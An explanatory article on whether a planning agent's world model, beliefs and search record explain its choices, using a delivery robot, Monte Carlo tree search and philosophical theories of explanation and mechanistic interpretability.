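# Do a planning agent's internal models explain its choices?

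## How a planning agent chooses an action

In artificial intelligence, a planning agent is a system that picks an action by predicting what several actions would lead to and comparing the results. Chess programs, route finders and many robots work this way. The part that makes the predictions is called a model, or world model. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, traces the idea to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that living things carry working models of their surroundings and use them to try out actions before moving. Other AI systems are not designed to make this comparison. For example, a trained network can turn a camera image directly into a steering command.

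A planning agent acts on predictions stored as numbers in memory. Whether inspecting them is enough to explain its choices depends partly on what an explanation has to do, which philosophers dispute, and partly on what the planner has in memory when it acts. *Explainable Planning* (Fox, Long and Magazzeni, 2017) argues optimistically that planners use explicit models and that the rule behind each choice is transparent, at least to the programmer. But Fox and colleagues also warn that retelling the algorithm's steps in plain English is usually not what the questioner wants, and that "because it got me closer to the goal" does not answer the question. *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues, 2026) states that the statistics this search method leaves behind "do not directly explain why one action was chosen".

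### Objective, model, belief and search

A planning agent chooses an action using an objective, a model, a belief and a search procedure. The objective is a number that the agent tries to maximize or minimize, such as games won or minutes spent. The model predicts what follows from an action. People may have written it, as with the rules of chess, or the agent may have learned it from data. The belief is the set of probabilities that the agent assigns to whatever it cannot observe directly. The search procedure determines which futures the agent computes and how it uses them to choose an action.

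Engineers don't always distinguish an agent's world model, belief, reward and planner, and they sometimes use "world model" for several of them at once. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 400 works, clearly separates the reward and the planner from the world model they use. Belief is a separate component because most agents see only part of their surroundings. The standard formalism for such cases is the partially observable Markov decision process, in which a hidden state changes with each action and the observation depends on that state. The agent receives only the observation, so it has to hold a belief about the state and revise it as observations come in.

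### A delivery robot

Suppose a robot has to carry a parcel across a river. The bridge takes 10 minutes if it is open and 40 if it is closed, because the robot finds the barrier only on arrival and has to double back. The road always takes 20 minutes. The robot's objective is to minimize its average travel time. Its model consists of those three travel times, and its belief is that the bridge is closed with probability 0.2. Its search simply calculates the average time for each route and picks the shorter.

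To compare a certain 20 minutes with an uncertain 10 or 40, the robot uses expected value. It multiplies each possible result by its probability and adds up the products:

- bridge: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 40 = 16 minutes
- road: 20 minutes

So the robot takes the bridge. If *p* is the probability that the bridge is closed, the bridge route takes 10 + 30*p* minutes on average, which equals the 20 minutes for driving round when *p* is 1/3. The robot takes the bridge if its estimate of *p* is below 1/3 and drives round if it is above. The estimate can therefore be quite wrong without changing the robot's choice. For example, it would take the bridge whether it put *p* at 0.05 or 0.3.

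Now the robot gets a reading from a cheap sensor at the bridge. When the bridge is closed, the sensor reports "closed" with probability 0.8. When the bridge is open, it still reports "closed" with probability 0.2. This time the sensor reports "closed". Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the new belief:

$$P(\text{closed} \mid \text{report}) = \frac{P(\text{report} \mid \text{closed})\,P(\text{closed})}{P(\text{report} \mid \text{closed})\,P(\text{closed}) + P(\text{report} \mid \text{open})\,P(\text{open})}$$

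$$= \frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.8} = \frac{0.16}{0.32} = 0.5$$

Counting days shows why the robot's belief that the bridge is closed is only 0.5 after the sensor reports "closed". Out of 100 days, the bridge is closed on 20, and the sensor reports "closed" on 16 of them. The bridge is open on the other 80, and the sensor wrongly reports "closed" on 16 of those. Half of the 32 reports of "closed" are therefore wrong. With a belief of 0.5, the bridge takes 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 40 = 25 minutes on average, while the road still takes 20, so the robot chooses the road.

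On half the days when this happens, the bridge is open and the robot has wasted 10 minutes. The choice was still the better one given the information the robot had. If the sensor had reported "open", the probability of a closed bridge would have dropped to about 0.06 and the bridge's expected time to just under 12 minutes. The trip takes an average of 14.4 minutes with the sensor, across both kinds of report, and 16 without it, so the sensor saves an average of 1.6 minutes a trip. A planner that has "check the sensor" among its possible actions can calculate this saving before it checks.

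The sensor is only one way to end up on the road, though. Go back to the robot with no reading and a belief of 0.2, and change one other ingredient at a time:

- Give it a different objective, the best chance of arriving within 30 minutes. The road is certain to make it and the bridge makes it four times in five, so the robot takes the road.
- Put an error in the model, 70 minutes for a closed bridge where 40 is right. The bridge now comes out at 22 minutes and the robot takes the road.
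- Replace the exact calculation with a hasty search that imagines just two bridge trips and averages them. In 36% of cases at least one imagined trip meets a closed bridge, the average comes to 25 or more, and the robot takes the road.

An observer on the kerb would see all of these robots do the same thing, but each takes the road for a different reason, and one of them is making a mistake that someone should fix.

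### Monte Carlo tree search

The robot can compute every future it has, but most planners have too many to do so. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and reinforcement learning, estimates that a player has about 35 available moves in a chess position and 200 in a Go position, and that games last about 80 and 250 moves respectively. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) notes that size also makes a search harder to understand, since a person can easily spot the problem in a robot's short plan but could be overwhelmed trying to read a larger search.

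Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) deals with the numbers by sampling. In 1993 the physicist Bernd Brügmann wrote a Go program that played random moves to the end of the game, over and over, and averaged the results for each opening move. It played poor Go, but better than chance, and it needed no expert knowledge of what a good position looks like. Rémi Coulom added a tree in 2006, so that the program could concentrate its samples on the lines that were going well. The root of the tree is the present situation, the branches are actions, and the nodes are the situations they lead to. The tree grows by repeating one cycle, typically between a thousand and ten thousand times:

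1. Selection. Start at the root and follow the branches downwards, at each node taking the action with the highest score under a selection rule, until the path leaves the part of the tree that already exists.
2. Expansion. Use the model to work out the situation that the last action leads to, and add it to the tree as a new node.
3. Evaluation. Estimate how good the new node is. The early programs did this with a playout, a game of random or nearly random moves continued to the end.
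4. Backup. Carry the result back up the path to the root. For every action on the path, add one to its visit count and fold the result into its average.

If an action has *N* visits and an average value *Q*, and the new result is *G*, the backup replaces *Q* with (*N* × *Q* + *G*) / (*N* + 1), which is just a running average.

For the delivery robot at a belief of 0.5, the cycle would be very short. Each simulated bridge trip draws the bridge's state at random and takes 10 or 40 minutes, and each simulated road trip takes 20. The average for the bridge varies a lot at first and then settles near 25 minutes.

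AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, evaluates positions with a trained neural network instead of playouts. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the network's two outputs. The value estimates how the game will end from a given position. The policy gives each legal move a probability, which the search uses as a prior, an initial estimate of which moves are worth exploring. The search still uses the rules of the game as its model.

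The selection rule has to balance these numbers. In the version that Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, give for AlphaZero's successor MuZero, the search takes the action *a* with the highest score in situation *s*, where

$$\text{score}(s,a) = Q(s,a) + c \cdot P(s,a) \cdot \frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

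*Q* is the average value of the action so far, *P* is its prior and *N* is its visit count. The sum under the root sign counts the visits to all the actions available in *s*. The factor *c* starts at 1.25 and increases slowly as visits accumulate. The first term favours actions that have turned out well. The second is a bonus for actions that the policy network rates highly and the search has seldom tried, and it shrinks with each visit to the action. UCT, an older rule that Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published in 2006, has the same form without the prior, so it treats all untried actions alike.

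To illustrate the rule with invented numbers, suppose the search has run 100 simulations from a position with three moves, scoring outcomes from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win.

| Move | Average value *Q* | Prior *P* | Visits *N* | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 0.60 | 84 | 0.09 | 0.64 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.39 | 16 | 0.29 | 0.74 |
| C | 0 (never tried) | 0.01 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

The next simulation goes to B, although A looks better, because the search has tried B far fewer times. C's bonus grows as the other moves collect visits, but it reaches only about 0.36 after 800 simulations, the number AlphaZero ran for each move in training. As long as A's average stays near 0.55, the search ends without ever trying C. C could be a blunder or a brilliant move, and the search's only information about it is the network's prior of 0.01.

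When time runs out, the program normally plays the action with the most visits at the root, which need not be the one with the highest average. *Learning to Play* explains that a high average may rest on a few lucky samples, while an action can collect many visits only if its results stay good under repeated sampling. During training, AlphaZero instead drew its move at random in proportion to the visit counts, and Silver and colleagues also added noise to the priors at the root. Chance is therefore part of the explanation for a move from one of those games.

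### What the search stores

After a search, the tree is still in memory. MuZero's tree stores five entries for each action: its visit count, its average value, its prior, the model's predicted reward, and the model's predicted next state. Anyone can read off the line of play with the most visits, or check how often the search considered a particular reply.

Even so, the search tree is an incomplete record of the choice. If a program uses playouts, it adds only their results to the tree and discards the moves. If a network does the evaluating, the tree receives only a number, and the basis for that number stays inside the network. *Q* for a move averages the evaluations of every line searched beneath it, so there may be no single line that accounts for it. And because the selection rule gives unpromising actions few samples, the tree holds the least evidence about the options that people tend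 to ask about. Lu and colleagues address this by running extra simulations when a question concerns a branch with few samples, but those simulations happen after the choice and play no part in it.

### "Why the road?"

Someone sees the robot on the road, next to an open bridge, and asks why. The survey *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) notes that questions of this form carry an unspoken comparison, this plan as opposed to all the others. Here there is only one other. The robot could show the questioner:

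- its objective, the fewest minutes on average;
- its model, with 10 or 40 minutes for the bridge and 20 for the road;
- its belief that the bridge was closed, 0.2 before the sensor report and 0.5 after it, together with the sensor's error rates;
- the two expected times, 25 minutes against 20;
- if it sampled, the number of simulated trips on each route and their averages.

The agent could also work out two facts it never stored by rerunning the comparison with different inputs. It would have taken the bridge without the sensor report, with an expected time of 16 minutes, and it would still have taken the bridge after the report if the revised probability had been below 1/3.

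This is much more than most machines can provide, and it helps that the numbers are in minutes. Fox and colleagues reject an answer that only shows two heuristic values, unless someone translates them into terms that mean something to the person asking. Comparing 25 minutes with 20 meets this standard, but comparing 84 visits with 16 probably doesn't.

In *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, Baier, Keane and colleagues distinguish three things a person may want explained: the decisions and what led to them, the workings of the algorithm, and the environment as the agent's world model represents it. The person on the kerb most likely wants the first, but may then ask why the robot thought the bridge was closed one day in five. Somebody entered that 0.2, or the robot estimated it from earlier trips. The record of this choice includes the number but not where it came from.

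## What an explanation of a choice has to do

The delivery robot can show the person on the kerb the numbers behind its choice. Whether those numbers would explain why it took the road depends on what an explanation is. Since the 1940s philosophers have proposed several accounts, some for science in general and some for human action, and these accounts differ on which of the robot's numbers would count as an explanation.

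### Deduction from laws

Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, treated an explanation as an argument. Its conclusion describes the event. Its premises are general laws together with "antecedent conditions", the facts that held before the event or during it. They set four conditions:

- The conclusion follows logically from the premises.
- The premises include a general law, and the deduction needs it.
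- Experiment or observation could, at least in principle, test the premises.
- The premises are true.

By this standard, "the car turned over because a tyre blew out at high speed" is incomplete, since nobody could have predicted the accident from the blowout alone. Hempel and Oppenheim held that explanation and prediction have the same form and differ only in whether someone assembles the premises after the event or before it.

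Such an argument is easy to write for the robot. The law is that any robot running this program takes the route with the lower expected time. The conditions are the travel times, the initial belief of 0.2, the sensor's error rates and the report of "closed". It follows that the robot takes the road, and anyone with this information could have worked that out before it moved. The model and the belief therefore qualify as premises. The stored expected times can be left out because they follow from the rest.

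The premises have to be true, but the robot's model doesn't have to be accurate. If the model wrongly lists 70 minutes for a closed bridge, the premise is that the model lists 70 minutes, which is true.

In 1948, Hempel and Oppenheim explained purposeful behaviour by the desire and belief that an agent has before acting, which are ordinary antecedent conditions. Many philosophers at the time thought such behaviour needed a different kind of explanation, because its goal lies in the future. Hempel and Oppenheim replied that the goal itself does not cause the action, and may never come about. They also warned that people like to invent motives after the event, so a motive explains an action only if tests can show that the agent had it. This is easier to test in the robot than in a person, since an engineer can read the robot's objective and belief out of memory.

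The account has trouble with the direction of explanation. In *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, van Fraassen (1980) tells a story about a tower that casts a shadow on a terrace. The owner explains the shadow's length by the tower's height, the position of the sun and the laws of trigonometry. But the same laws allow anyone to deduce the height from the shadow, and the shadow does not explain the tower's height. The same problem arises with the robot. One can correctly deduce from its route, travel times and program that it put the probability of a closed bridge at 1/3 or more, but the route did not produce that belief.

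One way to repair the deductive account is to require that the premises describe causes. Van Fraassen instead made explanation depend on who is asking. In his story, a maid reports that the owner of a tower chose its height so that the shadow would reach the terrace where he had once declared his love, so the shadow he wanted explains the tower's height. Likewise, an operator who wants robots off the bridge might raise the initial belief to 0.4 by hand. The estimated time for the bridge is then 22 minutes, and the route the operator wanted explains the belief.

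Chance also makes choices harder to explain by deduction. Hempel and Oppenheim limited their essay to laws without exceptions, but the robot with the hasty search takes the road in 36% of cases, so its route cannot be deduced from its setup. Salmon, in *Four Decades of Scientific Explanation*, considered it untenable to restrict explanation to deductions when physics suggests that the universe is not deterministic. We can deduce a computer program's choice by adding the random numbers it drew to the premises, but few people asking about the choice would learn much from those numbers.

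### Making a difference

James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) gives a causal account of explanation, in which a factor explains an outcome if an intervention on that factor would change the outcome. An intervention is a change to the factor that affects the outcome only through that factor. An explanation then lets people work out what would have happened if things had been different.

An engineer can carry out these interventions on the robot. Changing the report to "open" sends the robot over the bridge, and so does setting its belief to any value below the threshold of 1/3. The belief therefore affected the choice only through whether it was below the threshold.

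The same method separates the numbers that the choice depended on from copies of them. If the robot displays its expected times on a screen, editing the screen does not change the route. Similarly, a search record that the program logs after choosing may be accurate, but it did not affect the choice.

Backup causes are a standard problem for this account. Suppose a dispatcher was watching and would have ordered the robot onto the road the moment it turned towards the bridge. Lowering the belief would then have left the route unchanged, although the robot plainly acted on that belief. Woodward's solution is to lower the belief while holding fixed what the dispatcher actually did, which was to give no order. The route then changes, so the belief counts as a cause. Applying this solution requires knowing which parts of the system affect which others. That is easy to work out for a short program,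 but for a neural network with millions of weights it may be what researchers are trying to discover.

### Showing the mechanism

Wesley Salmon's later work and Carl Craver's *Explaining the Brain* (2007) hold that explaining something means showing how it comes about. For Craver this requires describing the parts of a system, what they do, and how their organisation produces the behaviour. The robot's mechanism runs from the sensor signal to the revised belief, then to the two averages, the comparison and the steering command. Its model, belief and search record are states along the way. A list of these states does not fully describe the mechanism, because it leaves out how each one produces the next.

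Such a description could continue down to the logic operations that make up the comparison, and then to the transistors that carry them out. Craver argues that it should stop at what is relevant to the behaviour being explained, since a mechanism is always the mechanism of some particular behaviour. The robot would still take the road if an engineer replaced its processor with one of a different design, so the processor's design does not belong in the description.

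The history of AI supports the critic's worry that detail can obscure the point. *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues, 2020) recounts how the first expert systems, programs that applied hand-written rules to problems such as diagnosis, answered "why?" with a trace of the rules that had led to the decision. The traces lacked information about the system's goals and strategy, which a later generation of systems tried to supply. The paper concludes that a system is not explainable merely because it manipulates symbols that people can read. The same caution applies to the robot's record, which is at least as readable as those traces.

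### Why this rather than that

A full list of causes for the robot's trip would include its battery, the parcel and the existence of the road. These don't explain why it took the road rather than the bridge, because it would have needed them for the bridge too. Peter Lipton's paper *Contrastive Explanation* (1990) states the general condition. To explain why one thing happened rather than another, one has to cite a cause of the first that has no counterpart in the history of the second.

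Van Fraassen's example is Adam. If the question is why he ate the apple rather than a pear, the answer is that Eve offered him an apple. If it is why he ate the apple rather than refusing it, the answer has to mention his motives. The essay *Explanation's Many Contrasts* adds the question why Adam, rather than Satan, ate it. The alternative in such a question is called the foil, and different foils pick out different parts of the robot's record:

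- Why the road rather than the bridge? The expected times were 20 and 25 minutes.
- Why the road today, when it took the bridge yesterday? The sensor reported "closed" today. The travel times were the same on both days, so they cannot be the answer.
- Why did this robot take the road when an identical one took the bridge? The other robot had no sensor.
- Why the road rather than waiting at the barrier? The program never considered waiting, and the search record contains nothing about it.

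So the search record contains the answer to a contrastive question only if the search evaluated the foil. Otherwise the answer has to come from whoever wrote the list of actions.

Tim Miller's 2019 review, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, brought this work and findings from psychology to AI researchers. People who ask why something happened usually have an alternative in mind, and they expect one or two causes, not all of them. They also find causes more helpful than probabilities. This is awkward for planning agents, which have many probabilities. "The sensor reported the bridge closed" will probably help the person on the kerb more than "the probability was 0.5".

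Some philosophers doubt that contrast adds anything. *The Contrast Theory of Why-Questions* argues that, properly understood, "why P rather than Q?" and a plain question about a proposition should have equivalent readings. Lipton replies that someone can explain a contrast without explaining the fact itself. The two expected times fully explain why the robot took the road rather than the bridge, but not why it set out at all. A defender of plain questions could still include the foil in the proposition, as in "the robot took the road today and not yesterday". The disagreement matters little to someone building an explainable robot, because somebody has to specify the foil in both versions.

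### Reasons

People usually explain each other's actions by what the person wanted and believed, and rarely mention laws or mechanisms. Donald Davidson's *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963) called this pair the "primary reason" for an action. It consists of a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind and a belief that this action is of that kind. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, many philosophers at the time were convinced that reasons could not be causes, so that even "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude" did not give a cause of his kneeling. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* says they held this view because they took explaining an action by reasons to mean fitting it into a larger pattern of rational behaviour, with no reference to laws.

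Davidson argued against them that a person can have a good reason to do something, and do it, but not for that reason. Only causation seems to distinguish this from acting for the reason.

The robot's objective corresponds to the wanting in Davidson's account, and the matching belief is that the road is quicker on average. The probability of 0.5 is one of the grounds for that belief. Davidson's argument also applies to the robot. Suppose an engineer has added a rule that sends every robot by road after dark, regardless of its calculations. On a dark evening the robot computes an average of 20 minutes by road and 25 by the other route, and takes the road. The calculation in its memory is correct and favours the road, but it had no influence on the route.

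Causation is not quite enough either, as Speaks (2004) points out in a discussion of deviant causal chains in notes on *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*. Davidson later gave the example of a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of another man on the rope and knows that letting go would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His reason caused the fall, but he did not drop the man for that reason. Similarly, the robot's calculation might overheat the processor and set off a failsafe that steers for the road. Davidson doubted that anyone could spell out the right kind of causal chain for human beings. It is easier for a planner, because the designer knows that the result of the comparison has to be the value that selects the action.

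In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), Daniel Dennett describes predicting a system's behavior by treating it as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want, and expecting it to act accordingly. On his view, if this works reliably, the system has beliefs and goals in the only sense that matters, and nobody has to look inside it. Dennett tells of a programmer who complained that a rival chess program thought it should get its queen out early. The remark helped predict the program's play, although no statement like it appeared anywhere in the code. An explanation by reasons can therefore be good even when nothing in the agent's memory matches it.

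One objection to Dennett is that his account makes beliefs a convenient fiction, and fictions do not explain. Dennett replies in *Real Patterns* (1991) that a pattern is real if it lets people predict with much less information than a full description would take.

A robot that minimises average time and a robot that maximises its chance of arriving within 30 minutes both take the road after a report of "closed", so an observer who sees only that trip cannot tell which objective the robot has. After a report of "open", the first takes the bridge and the second stays on the road. Watching more trips would distinguish them, but someone who wants an explanation today has only one trip to go on. They can identify the objective immediately by checking what the robot has stored.

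### An answer to somebody's question

Van Fraassen's positive account is that an explanation is an answer to a why-question, and that the context fixes which question someone is asking. He represents the question as a triple:

$$Q = \langle P_k, X, R \rangle$$

*P<sub>k</sub>* is the topic, here that the robot took the road. *X* is the contrast class, the topic together with its alternatives. *R* is the relevance relation, which determines what kind of reason the questioner wants. "Why does the blood circulate?" may be a request for the events behind it (the heart pumps) or for its function (to carry oxygen). Similarly, someone asking about the robot may want to hear about the sensor report or that the road gets the parcel there sooner.

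The question also presupposes that the topic is true and the alternatives are false. If either presupposition is wrong, the right response is a correction. For example, "Why did the robot decide that the bridge was closed?" calls for a correction because the robot never decided that. It put the probability at 0.5, and this stored belief is the information someone needs to reject the question.

Van Fraassen judges an answer against the background knowledge that the people in the conversation share, by how probable it is, how strongly it favours the topic over the alternatives, and whether some other answer makes it irrelevant. Someone who knows the program and the sensor expects the robot to be on the road on 32 days out of 100, the share of days with a report of "closed". Hearing that today was one of those days raises the probability to 1, and no answer can raise it further.

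"The bridge is closed one day in five" sounds just as sensible and is also true, but a robot with only this belief takes the bridge. "The bridge was closed" would be a better explanation on a day when it was, since the robot takes the road on 80% of such days. But once we know the report, knowing whether the bridge was really closed doesn't help predict the robot's choice. In van Fraassen's terminology, the report "screens off" the state of the bridge.

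A good answer can even lower the probability of what it explains. In his example, the ten most likely outcomes each have a probability of 0.099. The answer lowers the probability of the outcome it explains to 0.090 and the other nine to almost zero.

Kitcher and Salmon objected that this account puts no restriction on the relevance relation, so a horoscope could count as relevant to an event. Van Fraassen can reply that the answer still has to do well against accepted science, where a horoscope does badly. Kitcher and Salmon counter that any restriction strong enough to rule out such answers brings back an objective standard of explanation, which van Fraassen wanted to avoid. In *Empiricism and Scientific Methodology*, a chapter of the same book, van Fraassen maintains that explanatory power gives people a reason to use a theory but no extra reason to think it true.

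The objection is strong for a planning agent, because the questioner can choose which kind of reason to ask for but not what the program responded to. A pragmatic account of explanation therefore has to take its test of causes from another source.

### Are a network's mechanisms already explanations?

All these accounts can use the robot's record because people wrote the program and know what its numbers stand for. In many planning agents, a trained neural network supplies the model or evaluates positions, and nobody wrote down what its numbers mean. Two papers disagree about whether the internal workings of such a system count as an explanation.

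Mechanistic interpretability researchers examine and alter a network's internal parts to find the algorithms it has learned. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) propose the Explanatory View Hypothesis, which holds that this research can succeed because networks contain implicit explanations that people can extract and understand. They call the ideal form of such an explanation the "ur-explanation", which consists of the computations the network performs on its learned representations.

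A network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which produces a set of numbers called activations. An explanation *E* is explanatorily faithful to a network *M*, over some distribution of inputs, to the extent that the activations *s<sub>i</sub>* that *E* gives for each layer *i* match the network's real activations *x<sub>i</sub>*. Behavioural faithfulness is a weaker condition, requiring only that the explanation and the network produce the same outputs.

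The robot has no layers, but its intermediate numbers can illustrate the difference. Compare two explanations of how it chooses:

- It revises its belief by Bayes' rule, computes the expected time for the bridge, and compares that with 20 minutes.
- It takes the road whenever the sensor reports "closed".

Both explanations are behaviourally faithful, since they give the right route on every trip with the present sensor, but only the one with Bayes' rule reproduces the intermediate values, the belief of 0.5 and the average of 25 minutes. Their predictions differ with a worse sensor that reports "closed" on half of the days when the bridge is open. After a "closed" report from this sensor, the robot's belief that the bridge is closed is 0.16 / 0.56, or about 0.29. The bridge then takes 18.6 minutes on average, so the robot drives over it, whereas the simple rule predicts that it will take the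 road.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that there is an ur-explanation to find by adapting the "no miracles" argument from the philosophy of science, which holds that the success of scientific theories would be a miracle if they were not roughly true. They first apply it to networks, arguing that networks predict new data so well that they must have captured real structure. They then apply it to researchers' explanations, arguing that if an explanation predicts the activations layer by layer, it would be a strange coincidence if it were far from the ur-explanation.

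The activations also have to represent a property of the input, which means meeting three criteria borrowed from Jacqueline Harding. A probe, which is a simple classifier, must be able to read the property from the activations. Removing that information must make the network worse at its task. And it must be possible, by patching in activations from another input, to make the network treat its input as having a property that the input lacks.

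The argument gives good grounds for expecting structure in a network that generalises, but much weaker grounds for expecting a single explanation that researchers can recognise when they find it. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a companion paper by Ayonrinde and Jaburi, reports that two research groups studying the same task produced seemingly valid but incompatible mechanistic explanations of the same model. This shows that an explanation can pass the usual checks and still be false. It does not rule out a single correct explanation, because at least one group may be wrong.

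The definition's reliance on layers is a weak point. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, accept the distinction between the two kinds of faithfulness but note that a network's layers need not coincide with units that make sense to people. An engineer can often merge several layers into one, or split one into several, without changing what the network computes. An explanation could then describe the algorithm correctly but fail to match the network layer by layer. Gauderis and colleagues propose matching component by component, within a margin of error that the interpreter sets.

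They also cite a result by Sutter and colleagues (2025) that affects any claim that an explanation matches a network. Researchers can map any high-level explanation onto any network unless they assume that networks represent properties linearly, roughly as directions in the space of activations.

Explanatory faithfulness is also very easy to achieve by giving a complete trace of the network's computation, which matches every activation exactly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this the "straightforward explanation" and point out that it amounts to a formal proof that the network gives this output for this input. It is always available, but they consider it a poor explanation because it is neither concise nor illuminating. So they concede that how good an explanation is depends partly on what people can understand, even though the mechanism is in the network whether or not anyone understands it.

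Ayonrinde and Jaburi bridge this gap with a conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, people can understand everything important for the behaviour of such a system, and in its weak form, they can understand most of it. The alternative is that networks rely on "alien concepts" that no translation could make intelligible. They state that they offer no arguments for the principle, and add that without the weak form their field would be stuck. A year later, Gauderis and colleagues still call the weak form a conjecture and set up their formal results not to depend on it.

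Planning adds another limit, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi also acknowledge. Their explanations cover only the network, but the agent's actions come from the whole system. If a program consults its network hundreds of times in a search and plays the move its search visited most, even a perfect explanation of the network would not explain the move without the record of the search.

### Do explanations exist only for someone?

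Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, argue that nothing inside a machine is an explanation by itself. If a bank refuses someone a loan, the algorithm's "no" may be the reason, but it explains the refusal about as well as "because I said so" explains to a child why there is no second piece of candy. Their main example is the question "Why is that car red?" Possible answers are that it reflects light of a certain wavelength, that someone painted it red, that nobody painted it blue, that red is the owner's favourite colour, and that the dealer had no others. Each could be a reason, but which of them is an explanation depends on whether the person asking is in a physics lesson, a paint shop or a car showroom.

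On this account, a reason becomes a practical explanation when it is relevant to the purpose of the question and lets the hearer act in a more informed way. It has to be at least approximately true. For AI systems, the account has four requirements. The user must be able to understand the explanation and its consequences, it must be accurate enough, it must be truthful enough, and the user must feel that the search for an explanation is over.

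By this standard, the robot's record is material for an explanation. A customer who hears that the sensor reported a closed bridge knows why the parcel is late. A technician also needs the sensor's error rates. Someone who has never dealt with probabilities learns nothing from a belief of 0.5.

The car example shows that the choice among reasons depends on who is asking, but not that the reasons themselves do. If the owner's favourite colour had no influence on the purchase, citing it would be a mistake in every setting. If the robot had ignored its sensor, citing the sensor's report would mislead both the customer and the technician. The two papers agree about the choice among reasons. Ayonrinde and Jaburi write that the best explanation is relative to the interpreter's concepts and aims. The papers still differ on how much truth an explanation needs and how anyone can tell that it has succeeded.

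Besold and Uckelman argue that an explanation need not be true. They point to Thomson's, Rutherford's and Bohr's models of the atom, each of which explained more than the one before, though none was right. Hempel and Oppenheim held that if an account's premises turn out to be false, it never was an explanation, however good the evidence looked at the time.

An approximate account of atoms can support many correct predictions, but a false account of what caused a machine's single choice can lead someone to repair the wrong thing. Suppose the robot has no sensor report and took the road only because its model contains 70 minutes for a closed bridge. Someone who hears that the bridge was probably closed will be satisfied, may go to inspect the bridge, and will leave the 70 unchanged. Besold and Uckelman require approximate truth, but they set aside how much is enough, which is the question that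 matters for machines.

Their requirement that the user feel satisfied is weaker still, because a trusting person is satisfied too early and a suspicious person is never satisfied. Hempel and Oppenheim had already argued that a feeling of understanding proves little, using an example from Edgar Zilsel. People can easily understand why heavy bombing would destroy a town's morale, but they can just as easily understand why it would make the town defiant.

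The requirement that the hearer become able to act is much better, because others can check it. Besold and Uckelman cite a standard that Donald Michie proposed in 1988 for "ultra-strong" machine learning: the system has to present what it has learned so that a user performs better with it than by studying the data alone. They conclude that nobody can determine whether something is an explanation for someone else. That is true of what the hearer feels, but anyone can ask the customer to predict the robot's next route and check the answer.

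### Four tests

Each account describes something an explanation of a choice should do, and together they provide four tests to apply to an agent's model, belief or search record.

- **Causal test.** Would changing the cited item have changed the choice? This comes from Woodward, and Davidson's argument about reasons supports it.
- **Contrast test.** Does the answer account for this choice over the foil? This comes from Lipton and van Fraassen.
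- **Content test.** Does the answer refer to something identifiable in the world, such as a bridge or a delay? This comes from the accounts of reasons, since a belief is always a belief about something. Harding's criteria extend it to networks.
- **Understanding test.** Can the person asking use the answer to predict the agent or correct it? This comes from Besold and Uckelman, with Michie's measured performance in place of a feeling of satisfaction.

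No account demands all four:

| Account | Causal | Contrast | Content | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction (Hempel and Oppenheim) | in part | no | in part | no |
| Intervention (Woodward) | yes | in part | no | no |
| Mechanism (Salmon, Craver) | yes | no | no | no |
| Contrast (Lipton) | yes | yes | no | no |
| Reasons as causes (Davidson) | yes | no | yes | no |
| Intentional stance (Dennett) | no | no | yes | in part |
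| Why-questions (van Fraassen) | no | yes | no | in part |
| Explanatory faithfulness (Ayonrinde and Jaburi) | yes | no | in part | no |
| Practical explanation (Besold and Uckelman) | no | in part | no | yes |

Some of these verdicts are debatable. Deduction gets "in part" for causes because laws and prior conditions usually involve causes, although the tower and its shadow show that they don't have to. It also gets "in part" for content because its premises must be testable, but testable premises could still be about registers rather than bridges. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want explanations that people understand, but their definition of explanatory faithfulness does not include this requirement.

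The tests are independent of one another, as four bad answers to "why did the robot take the road rather than the bridge?" make clear:

- "Traffic on the bridge was heavy", from an app that composes its messages after the robot has chosen. The answer has a foil, is about the world and is easy to follow, but traffic played no part in the choice.
- "It had a parcel to deliver to an address on the other side." Without the parcel the robot would not have set out, but the bridge leads there too.
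- "Register 9 held a larger number than register 14." This is the comparison that decided the route, and an engineer with a table of registers could even predict the next trip from it. But it does not mention a bridge or a minute.
- The full calculation by Bayes' rule, given to a customer who has never met a conditional probability. Every line of it is correct and relevant, and the customer still has no idea what the robot will do tomorrow.

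## Planners whose models were written by people

Many planners work from a model that somebody typed in. The most widely used format is the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which describes an action by its preconditions, the facts that must hold before the agent can take it, and its effects, the facts that hold afterwards. Suppose the delivery robot has a model of this kind, with no probabilities for now. It leaves the depot at 9:00, and its model lists four actions:

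- Take the road. The robot must be at the depot. It ends up at the customer's address after 20 minutes.
- Drive to the barrier. The robot must be at the depot. It ends up at the barrier after 5 minutes.
- Cross the bridge. The robot must be at the barrier and the bridge must be open. It ends up at the address after 5 minutes.
- Take the ferry. The robot must be at the depot and have a ferry pass. It ends up at the address after 15 minutes.

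The model also states that the bridge opens at 9:30 and that the robot has no ferry pass. The quickest plan is the road.

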